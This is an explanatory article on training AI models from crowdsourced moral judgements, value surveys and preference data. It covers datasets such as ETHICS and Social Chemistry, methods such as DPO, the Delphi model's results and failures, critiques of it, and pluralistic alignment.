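# Learning AI values from aggregate human common sense and opinion data

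## What opinion and common-sense data are, and how a model is trained on them

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system learn standards of good and bad from data about people rather than from rules a programmer writes by hand. Some proposals use the judgements of large numbers of ordinary people, such as verdicts on everyday conduct, answers to national surveys of values, rankings of chatbot replies and votes in public consultations. Researchers gather these judgements into a corpus of training data and adjust a language model until its outputs fit them. This work is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human intentions and interests. Most of it dates from after 2018, and researchers disagree about whose judgements to collect, how to combine them and how much authority the result should have.

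People apply more standards than anyone can list, and most of those standards have exceptions that nobody thinks of until a case turns up. *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) gives the example that taking a penny lying on the street is usually acceptable, while taking cash from a wallet lying on the street is not. Almost anyone can judge the wallet case in a second, but a rule about found money would have to mention wallets, and then perhaps wallets with no name in them. *The Goofus & Gallant Story Corpus for Practical Value Alignment* (2025) makes the general point that values are implicit in a society and shift with the scenario, and that the open world supplies infinitely many scenarios. Training a model on people's judgements is meant to avoid this difficulty. It assumes that judging cases is easier than writing rules for them, and that a model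 given enough judged cases will learn the pattern behind them and apply it to cases nobody has judged. Much of that pattern is moral common sense, the everyday judgements about conduct that most members of a community accept and expect others to accept.

Computer scientists first tried to write common sense down. In 1984 Douglas Lenat began Cyc, a database into which trained staff entered everyday facts as statements in formal logic. From 1999 Open Mind Common Sense, a project at the MIT Media Lab, let volunteers enter such facts online in plain English. Both dealt mainly with how the world works and only in passing with how people should behave. Crowdsourced data on ethics appeared around 2018 with the published results of the Moral Machine, an online game in which players chose whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash. Several text datasets followed within three years. *ValueNet*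 (2021), a collection of annotated human attitudes, lists among its predecessors the ETHICS dataset of Hendrycks and colleagues, the Social Chemistry 101 corpus of everyday norms, and SCRUPLES, a set of ethical judgements on real-life anecdotes. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021), in *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, pooled existing datasets into 1.7 million judgements and trained a model called Delphi on them.

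### Four kinds of data

*Social Chemistry 101* (Forbes, Hwang and colleagues, 2020) collected rules of thumb about everyday conduct, such as "It is rude to run a blender at 5am." Paid online workers, known as annotators, read one-sentence situations from two Reddit forums, a collection of short stories and the Dear Abby advice column. For each situation, a worker wrote one to five rules that it brought to mind, as if teaching a five-year-old the basics of acceptable conduct. Workers then marked each rule on a dozen dimensions, including how good or bad the act is, whether it is legal, how much cultural pressure surrounds it and how many people would probably agree. The resulting Social Chemistry corpus has 292,000 rules about 104,000 situations. For most rules, the agreement figure is one worker's guess about other people's views, not a count. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral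 Norms?* (2025) describes a subset of 400 rules that do have counts, because 50 annotators judged each one. The subset includes rules like "It's bad to start relationships in the workplace," on which people could easily disagree.

Survey data already include counts of how many people gave each answer. Interviewers for the World Values Survey (WVS), a cross-national study of values that researchers repeat every few years, ask people to rate "avoiding a fare on public transport" from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable). In the World Values Survey (2024) file for the United States, which holds 2,596 interviews from 2017, 41% chose 1, 14.5% chose 5, and 1.8% chose 10. In the World Values Survey (2023) file for China, which holds 3,036 interviews from 2018, 75.2% chose 1. These percentages come from raw counts, without the weights statisticians use to match a sample to its population,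 so they give only a rough picture of either country.

In rankings of AI answers, people compare a chatbot's replies to a user. Suppose a manager asks whether to divide a bonus pool equally or by performance, and the model produces two replies, one for each option. An annotator picks the one she prefers, and the prompt with its chosen and rejected replies becomes a preference pair. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents a collection of such choices called Community Alignment, in which 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English. By default, language models produce similar candidate replies. If both replies recommend equal shares in slightly different words, the annotator's choice reflects a preference about wording, not fairness. To avoid this problem, Community Alignment uses candidates that were deliberately sampled to differ.

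In a public consultation, participants vote on general statements about how an AI should behave, such as "The AI should admit when it does not know the answer". They can agree, disagree or pass. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) collected public statements this way, turned them into a written set of principles and trained a model on the principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the process as a kind of majority rule, since the principles that most participants chose would govern.

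Verdicts and survey answers are mostly about what people may do, while rankings and consultation votes are about what an AI may do. A trainer who starts from survey opinions on fare-dodging therefore has to decide, without guidance from the survey, how to get from what passengers may do to what a chatbot should tell a passenger who asks.

### How the value surveys work

Much research on AI and culture relies on the World Values Survey (WVS). The political scientist Ronald Inglehart and his team started it in 1981 as an outgrowth of the European Values Study (EVS), and it has since covered more than 120 societies. According to the documentation for Wave 7, which began in 2017, national teams draw a probability sample of adults living in private households. The effective sample size must be at least 1,200 people, or 1,000 in countries with under two million people and 1,500 in very large or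 diverse ones. The teams translate the English master questionnaire into every language spoken by at least 15% of the population. Most interviews take place face to face, though the American team used the web and the telephone.

Respondents to the World Values Survey rate nineteen acts from never to always justifiable, including fare-dodging, cheating on taxes, divorce, euthanasia, the death penalty and a man beating his wife. They also say how important family, work and religion are in their lives, which qualities children should learn at home (up to five from a list of eleven), whom they would not want as a neighbour, whether most people can be trusted, and whether the government should have the right to monitor email. Some questions have nothing to do with right and wrong, such as whether respondents have gone without food and how often they think officials count votes fairly. Interviewers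 must read each question exactly as written, in the fixed order, and explain that there are no right or wrong answers. They also note whether anyone else was near enough to follow the conversation, which is sensible given how sensitive some of the questions are.

Researchers often combine the World Values Survey (WVS) with the European Values Study (EVS). The two programmes agreed to collect data jointly from 2017, with the EVS responsible for Europe and the WVS for the rest of the world. According to the EVS, the joint file for 2017 to 2022 contains more than 156,000 respondents from 92 countries and regions. The Integrated Values Survey (IVS) is a much longer series that merges both programmes' records back to 1981 and contains 466 surveys from 118 countries and territories. Some AI papers write "IVS" when they mean the joint file. The WVS launched its eighth wave in January 2024 and aims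 to cover more than 80 countries (World Values Survey, 2025), and the EVS began interviewing for its *Survey 2026* in December 2025. Until those data come out, the most recent opinions a model can learn from these surveys date from 2017 to 2022.

### From a text model to a trained one

All the training methods start from a pretrained language model. During pretraining, a program repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, so that it gives a higher probability to whatever comes next in an enormous amount of text. Because people wrote the text, the model already contains much information about what people think. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that if half the population believes a misconception, a good model should have that information but should not assert the misconception in half its answers. The training methods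 therefore have to select the behaviour people want from the wide range the model could produce.

Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen set of data. When the data are labelled verdicts, the model receives a scenario, such as "I broke into a building", and outputs a probability that the act is clearly wrong, say 0.6. The label for this scenario is "wrong". The program computes a loss, a number that grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks, and adjusts the parameters slightly so that the same input would now yield a little more than 0.6. After many thousands of these steps, the researchers test the model on scenarios that were not in the training data. Forbes and colleagues applied the same procedure to whole sentences. They joined each situation and its rule of thumb into one string and trained the model to predict the string, so that it could write rules for new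 situations.

That produces a model that judges or states norms. To change how a chatbot replies to requests, developers more often use preference pairs. The older recipe, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has three stages: fine-tune the model on good examples, train a second "reward model" to predict which reply people prefer, then adjust the chatbot by trial and error until it earns high rewards without drifting too far from where it began. Rafailov and colleagues found that the last two stages collapse into one. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), minimises this loss over all the pairs:

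loss = −log σ( β · log( π(w|x) / π₀(w|x) ) − β · log( π(l|x) / π₀(l|x) ) )

Here x is the prompt, w is the reply the annotator preferred (the winner), and l is the one she rejected (the loser). π(w|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives reply w to prompt x, and π₀(w|x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The developer chooses β, which sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to that copy. The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and log is the natural logarithm.

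At the start the two models are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and their logarithms are 0. σ is then 0.5, so in effect the model gives the two replies equal chances of winning, and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, σ rises to about 0.53 and the loss falls to 0.63. Pairs that the model still orders wrongly get the largest adjustments. Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

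*A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) also sets out the algebra that lets the method work without a reward model. For any reward function, an equation gives the model that would best earn the reward under a penalty for drifting from the starting model. Rearranged, the equation gives the reward of a reply as β times the logarithm of the ratio above, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two replies to the same prompt are compared, so training can use the model's own probabilities instead of a separate reward model.

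DPO trains on pairs of replies to a prompt, so survey answers have to be converted into that form. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) does this by giving a language model one respondent's demographic profile and answers to a group of related questions. The model writes a realistic dilemma, a reply consistent with the answers, and a contrasting reply. A second pass lengthens both replies until they sound like a chatbot's. Two thousand respondents from 20 countries yield roughly 500,000 such triplets. The team picked at random among three language models for the writing, to reduce the effect of any one model's bias. They checked a sample by hand, but the respondents never saw the replies that the dataset treats as their preferences.

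### One set of answers, three targets

Suppose 100 people judge whether it is acceptable to leave a party without saying goodbye, and 55 say it is while 45 say it isn't. To train a model on these judgements, a trainer needs to turn them into one target. The procedure for doing this is called an aggregation rule.

Under majority vote, the label is "acceptable", and training pushes the model's probability for that word towards 100%. The label leaves out the 45 people who disagreed, and it would be the same if 95 people had approved. Averaging codes the answers as 1 and 0 and gives the act a score of 0.55, slightly more acceptable than not. A distributional target keeps the shares, 55% and 45%, and trains the model to predict how people divide.

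With two options, the average and the distribution contain the same number, used differently. With ten, the average no longer shows how the answers were spread. Americans who rated fare-dodging gave it an average of about 2.9. A country where everyone chose 3 would score almost the same, but the Americans' answers clustered at 1, with a smaller cluster at 5 and 46 people at 10. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, keep the full distribution when they compare models with countries. For each option, they divide the number of people who chose it by the number who chose any option.

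The trainer can also leave the answers unaggregated. If the model trains on the 100 party verdicts one by one, the usual loss is lowest when it gives "acceptable" a probability of 55%, so it moves towards the distribution without anyone having computed it. Dataset builders can also drop the item. Hendrycks and colleagues had several workers relabel each scenario and discarded those with low agreement, which would probably exclude a 55–45 split. Preference pairs can hide a split too, because one annotator's choice does not show how the next would have chosen. For this reason, Community Alignment had at least ten people judge each of 2,582 prompts.

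### Describing opinion and prescribing conduct

A descriptive claim states what people think or do, and a normative claim states what ought to be done. "Fifty-five of 100 people find it acceptable to slip away from a party" is descriptive. "It is acceptable to slip away from a party" is normative, and it could be false even if all 100 people believed it. The distinction goes back to David Hume in the eighteenth century. Researchers apply it inconsistently to these datasets. Forbes and colleagues call their rules of thumb descriptive and place their work in a tradition of asking people for their judgements. Hendrycks and colleagues use much the same kind of labels but write that theirs test knowledge of what should be.

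Agarwal and colleagues make a similar distinction among survey questions. They sorted the joint EVS/WVS file into 59 groups of questions and kept the 41 about what people ought to do or value. They dropped the other 18, which concern perceptions of the world (are elections fair?) or personal habits (how often do you attend services?). This is a sensible filter for training data, but an answer to a question about right and wrong is still a fact about the person who gave it. For example, when a respondent strongly indicated that bribery is justifiable, their pipeline generates replies that justify bribery.

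Training turns a claim about what people think into a claim about what is right, often without anyone noting the change. A label records what annotators thought, and the loss rewards the model for reproducing it. The trained model then outputs "it's wrong", as Delphi did, although the data support only "most of our annotators would call it wrong".

### Four views and five questions

The four views in this debate differ mainly on how to treat that step. One view, found in ETHICS and Delphi, is that a model should learn the judgements that ordinary people share. Another, called pluralistic alignment, is that it should keep the differences between populations. A third, more indirect proposal is to have public opinion shape a constitution or model specification, a written set of principles that a developer then trains the model to follow. Critics of all three hold that opinion data cannot set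 the standard, however many people contribute, though it may still be useful for other things.

Researchers disagree on five questions. The first is how much moral common sense people share, within a country and across countries. The second is whether survey-style tests of a model's cultural values measure anything stable, or mostly the wording of the prompt. The third is how aggregating opinions affects disagreement and the people on the losing side of a 55–45 split. The fourth is whether a model that predicts moral opinion well also behaves in line with it. The fifth is whether a single corpus of any size could be enough to teach a model values.

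## The view that a model should learn ordinary people's shared judgements

The ETHICS and Delphi teams want a model to learn the judgements that most ordinary people would make about everyday conduct. Part of their case is that rules can conflict. When someone lies to spare a loved one's feelings, a rule against lying conflicts with a rule against hurting the people you love, and a program that holds only those two rules cannot tell which should give way. *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem with the early history of AI, when researchers tried to write intelligence down as logical rules and the rules failed on real inputs. Programs did much better once they learned patterns from many examples. The Delphi team expects the same of morality, because a judged example such as "speaking loudly in a library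 because it is on fire" already includes the exception to the rule.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe problems with narrower approaches. Computer scientists had proposed exact mathematical definitions of fairness, but many of these are incompatible with one another. Others had proposed fixed safety constraints, which may need many exceptions in the open world. The law doesn't settle what a machine should do either. It might allow a machine to kill a five-year-old girl who is scouting for the Taliban, but that would not mean the machine should kill her.

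In 2022, Jiang and colleagues wrote that humans can follow abstract directives but that AI in its current form cannot. That contrast is much weaker now that developers train models on written principles. Conflicting rules are still difficult for both people and machines.

The other argument for this view is about who chooses a machine's moral rules. Philosophers have never agreed on a set, so whoever writes the rules has to choose. In the 2022 version of their paper, Jiang and colleagues argued that scientists who made this choice alone would be imposing their own values, which is not their proper role. Using many people's judgements about simple, familiar situations leaves the designers less to decide. In the 2025 version, they claim only that the method reduces researchers' discretion, and they concede that complete neutrality may be impossible.

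### Rawls's procedure

The Delphi team takes its method from John Rawls, the American political philosopher. In a 1951 paper, Rawls proposed a "decision procedure for ethics". An investigator would collect various people's judgements on a range of moral situations and state the patterns behind them as general principles, which Rawls called "explications". The investigator would then apply these principles to new situations. Comparing many people's answers would filter out individual quirks and biases. Rawls meant this as a thought experiment, and nobody could have run it at scale in 1951. Cognitive scientists tried small laboratory versions about fifty years later.

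Delphi replaces Rawls's interviews with a crowdsourced dataset and his investigator with a neural network, but neither is an exact substitute. Rawls wanted the considered judgements of competent people, meaning those who are reasonable, informed and have nothing personal at stake, and anonymous online workers fit that description only loosely. His investigator would also produce principles that others could read and dispute, whereas a network stores whatever pattern it learns across billions of parameters.

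According to Jiang and colleagues, pooling many people's moral judgements is useful whether or not morality is objective. If there are objective moral truths, pooling may bring us closer to them, much as the average of many guesses at the number of marbles in a jar tends to be more accurate than a single guess. If morality is a human construction, the pooled judgements describe what people have constructed.

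Rawls later decided that common judgements were not enough, because a whole population can share a prejudice. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he argued that ethics must "work from both ends". Suppose most people in a town believe that women should not hold public office. That belief conflicts with a principle of equal liberty, and on reflection the theorist may reject the belief. Now suppose a principle forbids all lying, but nearly everyone thinks it right to lie to a murderer about where his victim is hiding. The theorist may then amend the principle. The theorist keeps adjusting principles and judgements until they fit together, a state known as reflective equilibrium. The Delphi team accepts Rawls's revision and says that principles of justice still have to correct the judgements Delphi supplies.

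### ETHICS

ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples, tests whether a model can predict moral judgements on which people broadly agree. Four of its five parts correspond to traditions in moral philosophy, and the fifth covers everyday moral intuition. Hendrycks and colleagues used several traditions because people support different ones, and because choosing a single idea, such as fairness, to represent all of ethics would be arbitrary.

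Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, wrote most of the examples, and other workers relabelled them. In the deontology part, which deals with duties, a character asks someone to walk the dog. The fact that the dog had a walk half an hour ago counts as a reasonable excuse, but the fact that the neighbours don't walk theirs does not. In the virtue part, the model has to identify the traits a man shows when he sees someone running for the lift and either holds the door or presses the button to close it.

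| Part | What the model has to judge | Agreement needed to keep an example | Score from guessing | ALBERT-xxlarge, normal test | ALBERT-xxlarge, hard test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | Whether a reason for unequal treatment, or a claim that someone deserves something, is reasonable | 4 of 5 workers | 6.3% | 59.9% | 38.2% |
| Deontology | Whether an excuse is reasonable, or a duty belongs to a role | 4 of 5 workers | 6.3% | 64.1% | 37.2% |
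| Virtue ethics | Whether a character shows a trait | 3 of 3 workers | 8.2% | 64.1% | 37.8% |
| Utilitarianism | Which of two experiences is more pleasant | Majority of 7 workers | 50% | 81.9% | 67.4% |
| Commonsense morality | Whether the narrator did something clearly wrong | 4 of 5 workers, or 95% of Reddit votes | 50% | 85.1% | 59.0% |

The commonsense part has about 10,000 short scenarios and 11,000 longer ones. Workers wrote the short ones in pairs, one in which the narrator does something clearly wrong and one in which the narrator does not. The longer ones come from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on whether the writer was at fault. Hendrycks and colleagues kept only posts with at least 100 votes and at least 95% agreement. They also removed highly political or sexual posts and avoided divisive topics such as mercy killing and capital punishment. Ten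 workers from India later relabelled each short test scenario, and their majority verdict matched the original label 93.9% of the time.

In 2020, ALBERT-xxlarge, the strongest of the fine-tuned models, averaged 71.0% on the normal test and 47.9% on a hard test made up of the examples that were most difficult for two smaller models. GPT-3, given a few worked examples in its prompt instead of fine-tuning, averaged 39.3% and 32.3%. The justice and deontology scores are low partly because the examples come in groups of four and a model gets credit only if it classifies all four correctly.

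For the utilitarian part, the model gives each scenario a number U. It is trained on pairs in which people found s₁ more pleasant than s₂, with the loss −log σ(U(s₁) − U(s₂)). This has the same form as the direct preference optimisation loss, with U in place of the scaled log-ratios. The numbers were often sensible, but one model scored winning $100,000 as more pleasant than winning $101,000, and the death of everyone on Earth as more pleasant than a severe car accident. The commonsense classifiers had similar flaws. In one scenario, the narrator advises a woman to have her ovaries sterilised "to improve the gene pool". Changing the woman's name from Lauren to Ruth lowered the classifier's probability that the narrator was clearly in the wrong from 55% to 46%.

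The models also did badly at recognising disputed cases. Hendrycks and colleagues collected about 1,000 long scenarios on which Reddit voters had split almost evenly, and checked whether models were less certain about these than about clear-cut ones. The best model scored 69% on this measure, where chance is 50%. This is a problem for anyone who wants to train on consensus alone, since users will also ask about disputed cases.

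### How Delphi works

Hendrycks and colleagues considered ETHICS large enough to test a model's grasp of ethics but too small to instil it. The Delphi team wanted to instil it, so it built a much larger collection, the Commonsense Norm Bank, from existing datasets. Most of the 1.7 million judgements come from four sources:

- Social Chemistry 101, with its rules of thumb about everyday conduct, supplies about 1.45 million.
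- Moral Stories supplies 144,000. Crowdworkers took rules from Social Chemistry and wrote short stories in which a character either follows or breaks the rule.
- Social Bias Frames supplies 28,000. Annotators had marked social media posts as offensive or not, and the team turned each post into the act of posting it.
- ETHICS supplies 21,000, all from the short commonsense scenarios.

A further 28,000 items, from the SCRUPLES dataset, ask which of two actions is worse, a use the team later set aside.

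The total overstates how many separate judgements people made. Social Chemistry has only 292,000 rules, and the team used templates to turn each one into several items. For instance, they used "It's okay to turn down trips you don't want to attend" as a statement for the model to accept and reversed it to "It's wrong to turn down trips…" for the model to reject. They also extracted the action from each rule and presented it alone, as a question, and with the situation that had prompted it. Each action in Moral Stories appears in six forms. The variation teaches the model to ignore differences of wording but adds no new moral opinions. Social Chemistry provides nearly nine-tenths of the material, so Delphi learned mostly from that dataset's American crowdworkers.

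The Delphi team started from UNICORN, a model that three of the team's members and a colleague had already built by fine-tuning T5-11B, a Google language model with 11 billion parameters. They had trained it on questions about how the physical and social world works, and the Delphi team chose it because moral judgement often depends on such knowledge. For example, a model needs some knowledge of electricity to recognise what is wrong with telling a child to touch a socket with a coin. UNICORN proved only slightly better than plain T5-11B as a starting point. Fine-tuning UNICORN on the Norm Bank took about 72 hours.

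Delphi handles two kinds of input. Given a statement such as "we should not pay women and men equally", it outputs a short phrase agreeing or disagreeing, here "no, we should". Given a situation, it outputs one of three labels (positive, negative, or "discretionary" for matters of personal choice) and a few words such as "it's rude". In the team's favourite example, Delphi labels killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. It also labels exploding a nuclear bomb to save a child wrong, whereas GPT-3 called it good. Delphi calls throwing a ball okay, throwing a metal ball dangerous and throwing a meatball rude.

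### What the scores show

Delphi agreed with people on 92.8% of examples it had not seen in training, an average of 91.2% for situations and 94.3% for yes-or-no statements. The team showed each answer to three crowdworkers and counted it as correct if most of them found it plausible. On a stricter test, in which Delphi had to choose the right one of three labels for a situation, it scored 80.4%. Many of the errors confused "positive" with "discretionary", where the boundary is vague. When the team merged those two labels, accuracy rose to 93.5%.

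GPT-3 scored 60.2% with no examples in its prompt and 82.8% with thirty. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with no examples, scored 79.4% and 79.5%. These models date from 2020 to 2023, so the comparison is dated. Jiang and colleagues concluded from it that general training alone does not enable a language model to predict human moral judgement fully, and that models need explicit moral teaching. The scores are only weak evidence for that conclusion. Thirty examples raised GPT-3's score by more than 20 points, so its low score without examples was probably due in part to unfamiliarity with the task and its labels. GPT-4 might also have scored higher with examples.

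An experiment with less training data supports the same conclusion. The team trained T5-large, a smaller model than the one behind Delphi, on 0.1% of the Norm Bank, about 1,400 items, and it scored 86.9%. Training on the full set raised the score to 93.2%. Most of what the model needed was apparently present after pretraining, and a small sample was enough to bring it out. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to train a model on common judgements with little data, but it weakens the argument for a moral textbook of 1.7 million entries.

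The claim that examples capture context has better support. The team trained one model on bare actions such as "ignoring" and another on a mixed set that included fuller situations, such as ignoring a friend's phone call during working hours. Although the mixed set was one-seventh the size, the model trained on it was more accurate (89.7% against 87.1%). The team also wrote 259 new situations by adding details to simple ones. Delphi was correct on 88.7% of them, and GPT-3 was correct on 75.4% in its better run. Both models gave negative judgements of mowing the lawn at night, but only Delphi's output changed when the person lived in the middle of nowhere.

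Jiang and colleagues also tried Delphi as a component of other systems. After fine-tuning on 100 examples from each round of a hate-speech dataset, Delphi detected hate speech better than T5-11B or UNICORN did with the same examples. They also had a story generator propose five candidates for each next sentence and used Delphi's scores to choose among them. Human raters found the resulting stories more caring and fair than those from ordinary methods, and the language just as good. In a separate study, several of the same researchers and other colleagues used Delphi to steer agents in text-based games.

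### Where Delphi fails

The team put Delphi online as a public demo, which had received more than four million queries by 2022. People asked about things that no crowdworker had thought of, and some of Delphi's answers were bad. It labelled "performing genocide" wrong but "performing genocide if it creates jobs" okay, apparently because job creation usually appears alongside good actions. It labelled torturing a cat in secret cruel but torturing a cat "if others don't see it" okay, and practising the drums fine at 12:15 but rude at 12:30. It also labelled telling someone to "break a leg" rude.

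A person with unusual values would not make these mistakes, because anyone who understands why genocide is wrong knows that jobs cannot make up for it. Delphi had learned which combinations of words go with which verdicts, and this worked well on examples similar to its training data. The 92.8% figure comes from such examples, so it is weak evidence of how Delphi would perform when people try to make it fail.

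To measure social bias, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 identities, producing 8,094 statements such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi gave the wrong answer to 1.3% of them. It made no errors on statements about gender or sexual orientation, but its error rate was 6.1% for socioeconomic groups such as poor and homeless people, and 3.0% for people from particular continents. When the statements said that people *should have* a right, the overall rate fell to 0.2%. Delphi may therefore have treated some of the original statements as descriptions of the world, in which poor people are often denied their rights. Jiang and colleagues counted every error as bias, but noted that some could be failures of language understanding.

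Delphi's knowledge of other cultures was patchy. It correctly labelled greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek as normal in France and rude in Vietnam, but it also labelled eating with the left hand as normal in India and Sri Lanka, where many people consider it unclean and offensive. As far as the original datasets recorded, the annotators were mainly educated white Americans. A model that learns from such a group can at best reproduce that group's common sense, so more judgements from the same people would not fix the problem.

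### Two repairs

Jiang and colleagues built two improved systems, both of which move towards Rawls's later method. For Delphi+, they selected 78,131 queries from the public demo, many about gender, race and other identities. At least three annotators reviewed Delphi's answer to each query and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. Training on these reviewed answers alongside the Norm Bank cut the error rate on the human-rights statements from 1.3% to 0.7%, with no real loss of accuracy elsewhere. Crowdworkers still supplied the new judgements, but the researchers decided which subjects needed more of them.

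The hybrid system adds explicit rules to Delphi, which on its own labels "mass genocide for greater good" neutral. The hybrid breaks this phrase into parts, uses GPT-3 to write paraphrases, and runs Delphi on every piece. Delphi rates "mass genocide" negative, along with paraphrases such as "mass genocide in the name of the greater good", but rates "achieve a greater good" positive. Another model lists likely causes and consequences of the event. The system checks these against ten moral principles from the philosopher Bernard Gert, including "do not kill", and this check produces further negative verdicts.

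All the verdicts go into a graph, with a line between any two that contradict each other. A program then decides which to keep by maximising

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ, where xᵢⱼ ≤ 2 − xᵢ − xⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the program keeps verdict i and 0 if it drops it, and wᵢ is the weight of that verdict. The second sum covers the contradictory pairs, and xᵢⱼ can be 1 only if the program drops at least one verdict in the pair. Delphi's verdicts on the whole phrase and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, and all others have a weight of 1. Keeping a verdict adds its weight to the total, and dropping it adds 1 for each contradiction with a verdict that stays. The program drops a verdict of weight 3 only if that verdict contradicts at least three others that stay. It then takes a majority vote among the remaining verdicts, which for the genocide example gives "negative".

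The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than Delphi on a set of morally charged queries from the demo, but 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. It also lets a person see which verdicts led to the result and change a rule that seems wrong.

These repairs improve the systems but give up part of the original case for them, which was that learning from ordinary people would limit the designers' discretion. In the hybrid, the designers chose Gert's principles and set the weights, and they stress that other rules would have worked as well. For Delphi+ they chose which topics to correct, and for the bias test they chose the Universal Declaration as the standard, knowing that some people reject parts of it. These choices are defensible, and Rawls's later method requires choices like them. The remaining claim to neutrality is that a designer who starts from people's judgements has fewer such choices to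 make and can make them openly.

### Is a model that issues verdicts only describing opinion?

The Delphi team calls its model descriptive. Talat, Blix and colleagues rejected that description in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021), soon after Delphi appeared, and extended the criticism to all such models in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* (2022). They argue that even a perfect model of the Norm Bank could only reproduce the answers that a particular population gave at a particular time. Such a model might be useful for studying opinion, but researchers should then compare it with surveys and other established methods. Delphi, however, outputs moral judgements about situations. Because such judgements rank actions or states of the world as better or worse, they prescribe, whatever Delphi's makers intended. Quoting the team's own language, the critics add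 that a purely descriptive model would not need a "moral textbook" and that nobody would expect it to "reason about equity and inclusion".

In their full reply in 2022, Jiang and colleagues compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which reports moral opinions but does not endorse them and is not meant to reinforce them. They say Delphi's outputs can be read in the same way. Treating those outputs as binding would require a further argument, which they do not make. They warn users that the system is for research only, and acknowledge that people might take it for a moral authority anyway. The 2025 paper repeats that Delphi is not ready to guide anyone's decisions. It cites Talat and colleagues only once, on moral disagreement, and does not return to their argument about verdicts.

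The reply succeeds against the broadest form of the objection. Predicting a moral verdict doesn't require endorsing it, just as a lawyer can predict that a jury will convict without saying that the defendant deserves it. But unlike the World Values Survey, Delphi's outputs don't include who answered, when, or how many chose each option. Adding this information would have met much of the criticism. The reply is weaker still when Delphi is used inside another system. If a developer uses Delphi's score to determine which sentence a story generator keeps, the use is prescriptive, because the annotators' opinion controls an outcome and nobody reads the score as a survey result.

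Talat and colleagues also argue that conflicting judgements are no basis for a moral system. A survey can report disagreement, but a model that gives verdicts cannot endorse both sides. The Delphi team replies, more convincingly, that moral philosophers routinely start from conflicting intuitions and work towards consistent principles, as in the method of reflective equilibrium. But Delphi does not resolve conflicts this way, as the team admits, and instead learns whichever answer is most common.

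The remaining question is why the most common answer should count. Jiang and colleagues use the example of a jar of marbles. Talat and colleagues discuss a similar example from the statistician Francis Galton, who reported in 1907 that the average of many guesses at an ox's weight came very close to the truth. They argue that anyone can check an ox's weight, but there is no such check for morality. Averages also fail when the errors are all in the same direction. In parts of Europe, for example, most people hold hostile views of Roma, and a model trained on local opinion could learn them.

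Talat and colleagues' remaining objection is that people have no good way to dispute a verdict they think is wrong. Attitudes to slavery and homosexuality changed because people argued against what most others believed. A trained model cannot take part in such an argument, and no one in particular is responsible for its verdicts. The crowdworkers made the original judgements but have no control over how the model recombines them, and the developers can say they only collected what others thought. Talat and colleagues call the result "populism without democracy". They would rather have developers build specific safeguards, as carmakers fit seat belts without giving cars a sense of ethics. Jiang and colleagues agree that people should decide when and how automated systems use moral predictions, and they support regulation against misuse. But they offer no procedure for someone disadvantaged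 by a Delphi score to challenge it.

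## The view that a model should keep the differences between populations

Hiring Indian annotators would do little to fix Delphi's mistake about eating with the left hand in India if the trainer still wants one answer for everyone, because the group that supplies most of the data would set the answer for the other. Suppose 900 Americans and 100 Indians judge the act. Nearly all the Americans see nothing wrong with it, and nearly all the Indians find it unclean. The majority label is "normal", which is wrong for India. If the trainer recruits in proportion to population instead, Indians outnumber Americans by about four to one, and the label becomes "unclean", which is wrong for the United States.

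Researchers in pluralistic alignment conclude that aiming for a single answer is a mistake. In *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) argue that the usual training methods treat differences between people as noise around an average, although those differences show what various people value. Their practical argument is that a model used worldwide has to be adjustable, and developers cannot tell how adjustable it is if they measure it against one target. They also argue that many societies regard accepting competing values as good in itself, and that people deliberate better when they meet ideas other than their own.

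### Three forms of pluralism

Sorensen and colleagues define three ways a model can be pluralistic. The differences would show, for example, in how a model answers a user who asks whether her widowed mother should move in with her or go into a care home.

An *Overton-pluralistic* model presents all the reasonable answers to a question, either as a list or as one reply that combines them. The name comes from political science, where the Overton window is the range of policies that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a substantial part of the population would agree with it. The daughter would read the case for family care, the case for a care home and perhaps the case for paid help in her mother's own house, but the reply would leave out the option of letting her mother cope alone.

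A *steerable* model answers from a particular point of view on request. Given the question x and an attribute a, such as a religion, political philosophy or nationality, it must give an answer consistent with a. If the daughter asks what Confucian ethics would recommend, she should get an answer based on Confucian ethics, not a general answer that mentions Confucius.

A *distributionally pluralistic* model gives each answer as often as a reference population does. If 70% of Japanese adults would take the mother in, a model matched to Japan would recommend this in 70% of its replies.

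Matching a distribution is useful for simulating a population, for example to try out a questionnaire before paying for interviews. It is a strange way to give advice, because two daughters in the same position could get opposite recommendations by chance. Sorensen and colleagues say that this form is unsuitable where a model's behaviour must be tightly controlled, and that the model would express a harmful opinion as often as people hold it. The Overton form can instead give a poorly supported view the same space as a well-supported one, and someone has to decide which views are reasonable. With steering, someone has to decide which attributes to allow, and broad attributes such as nationality can hide differences among the people they describe.

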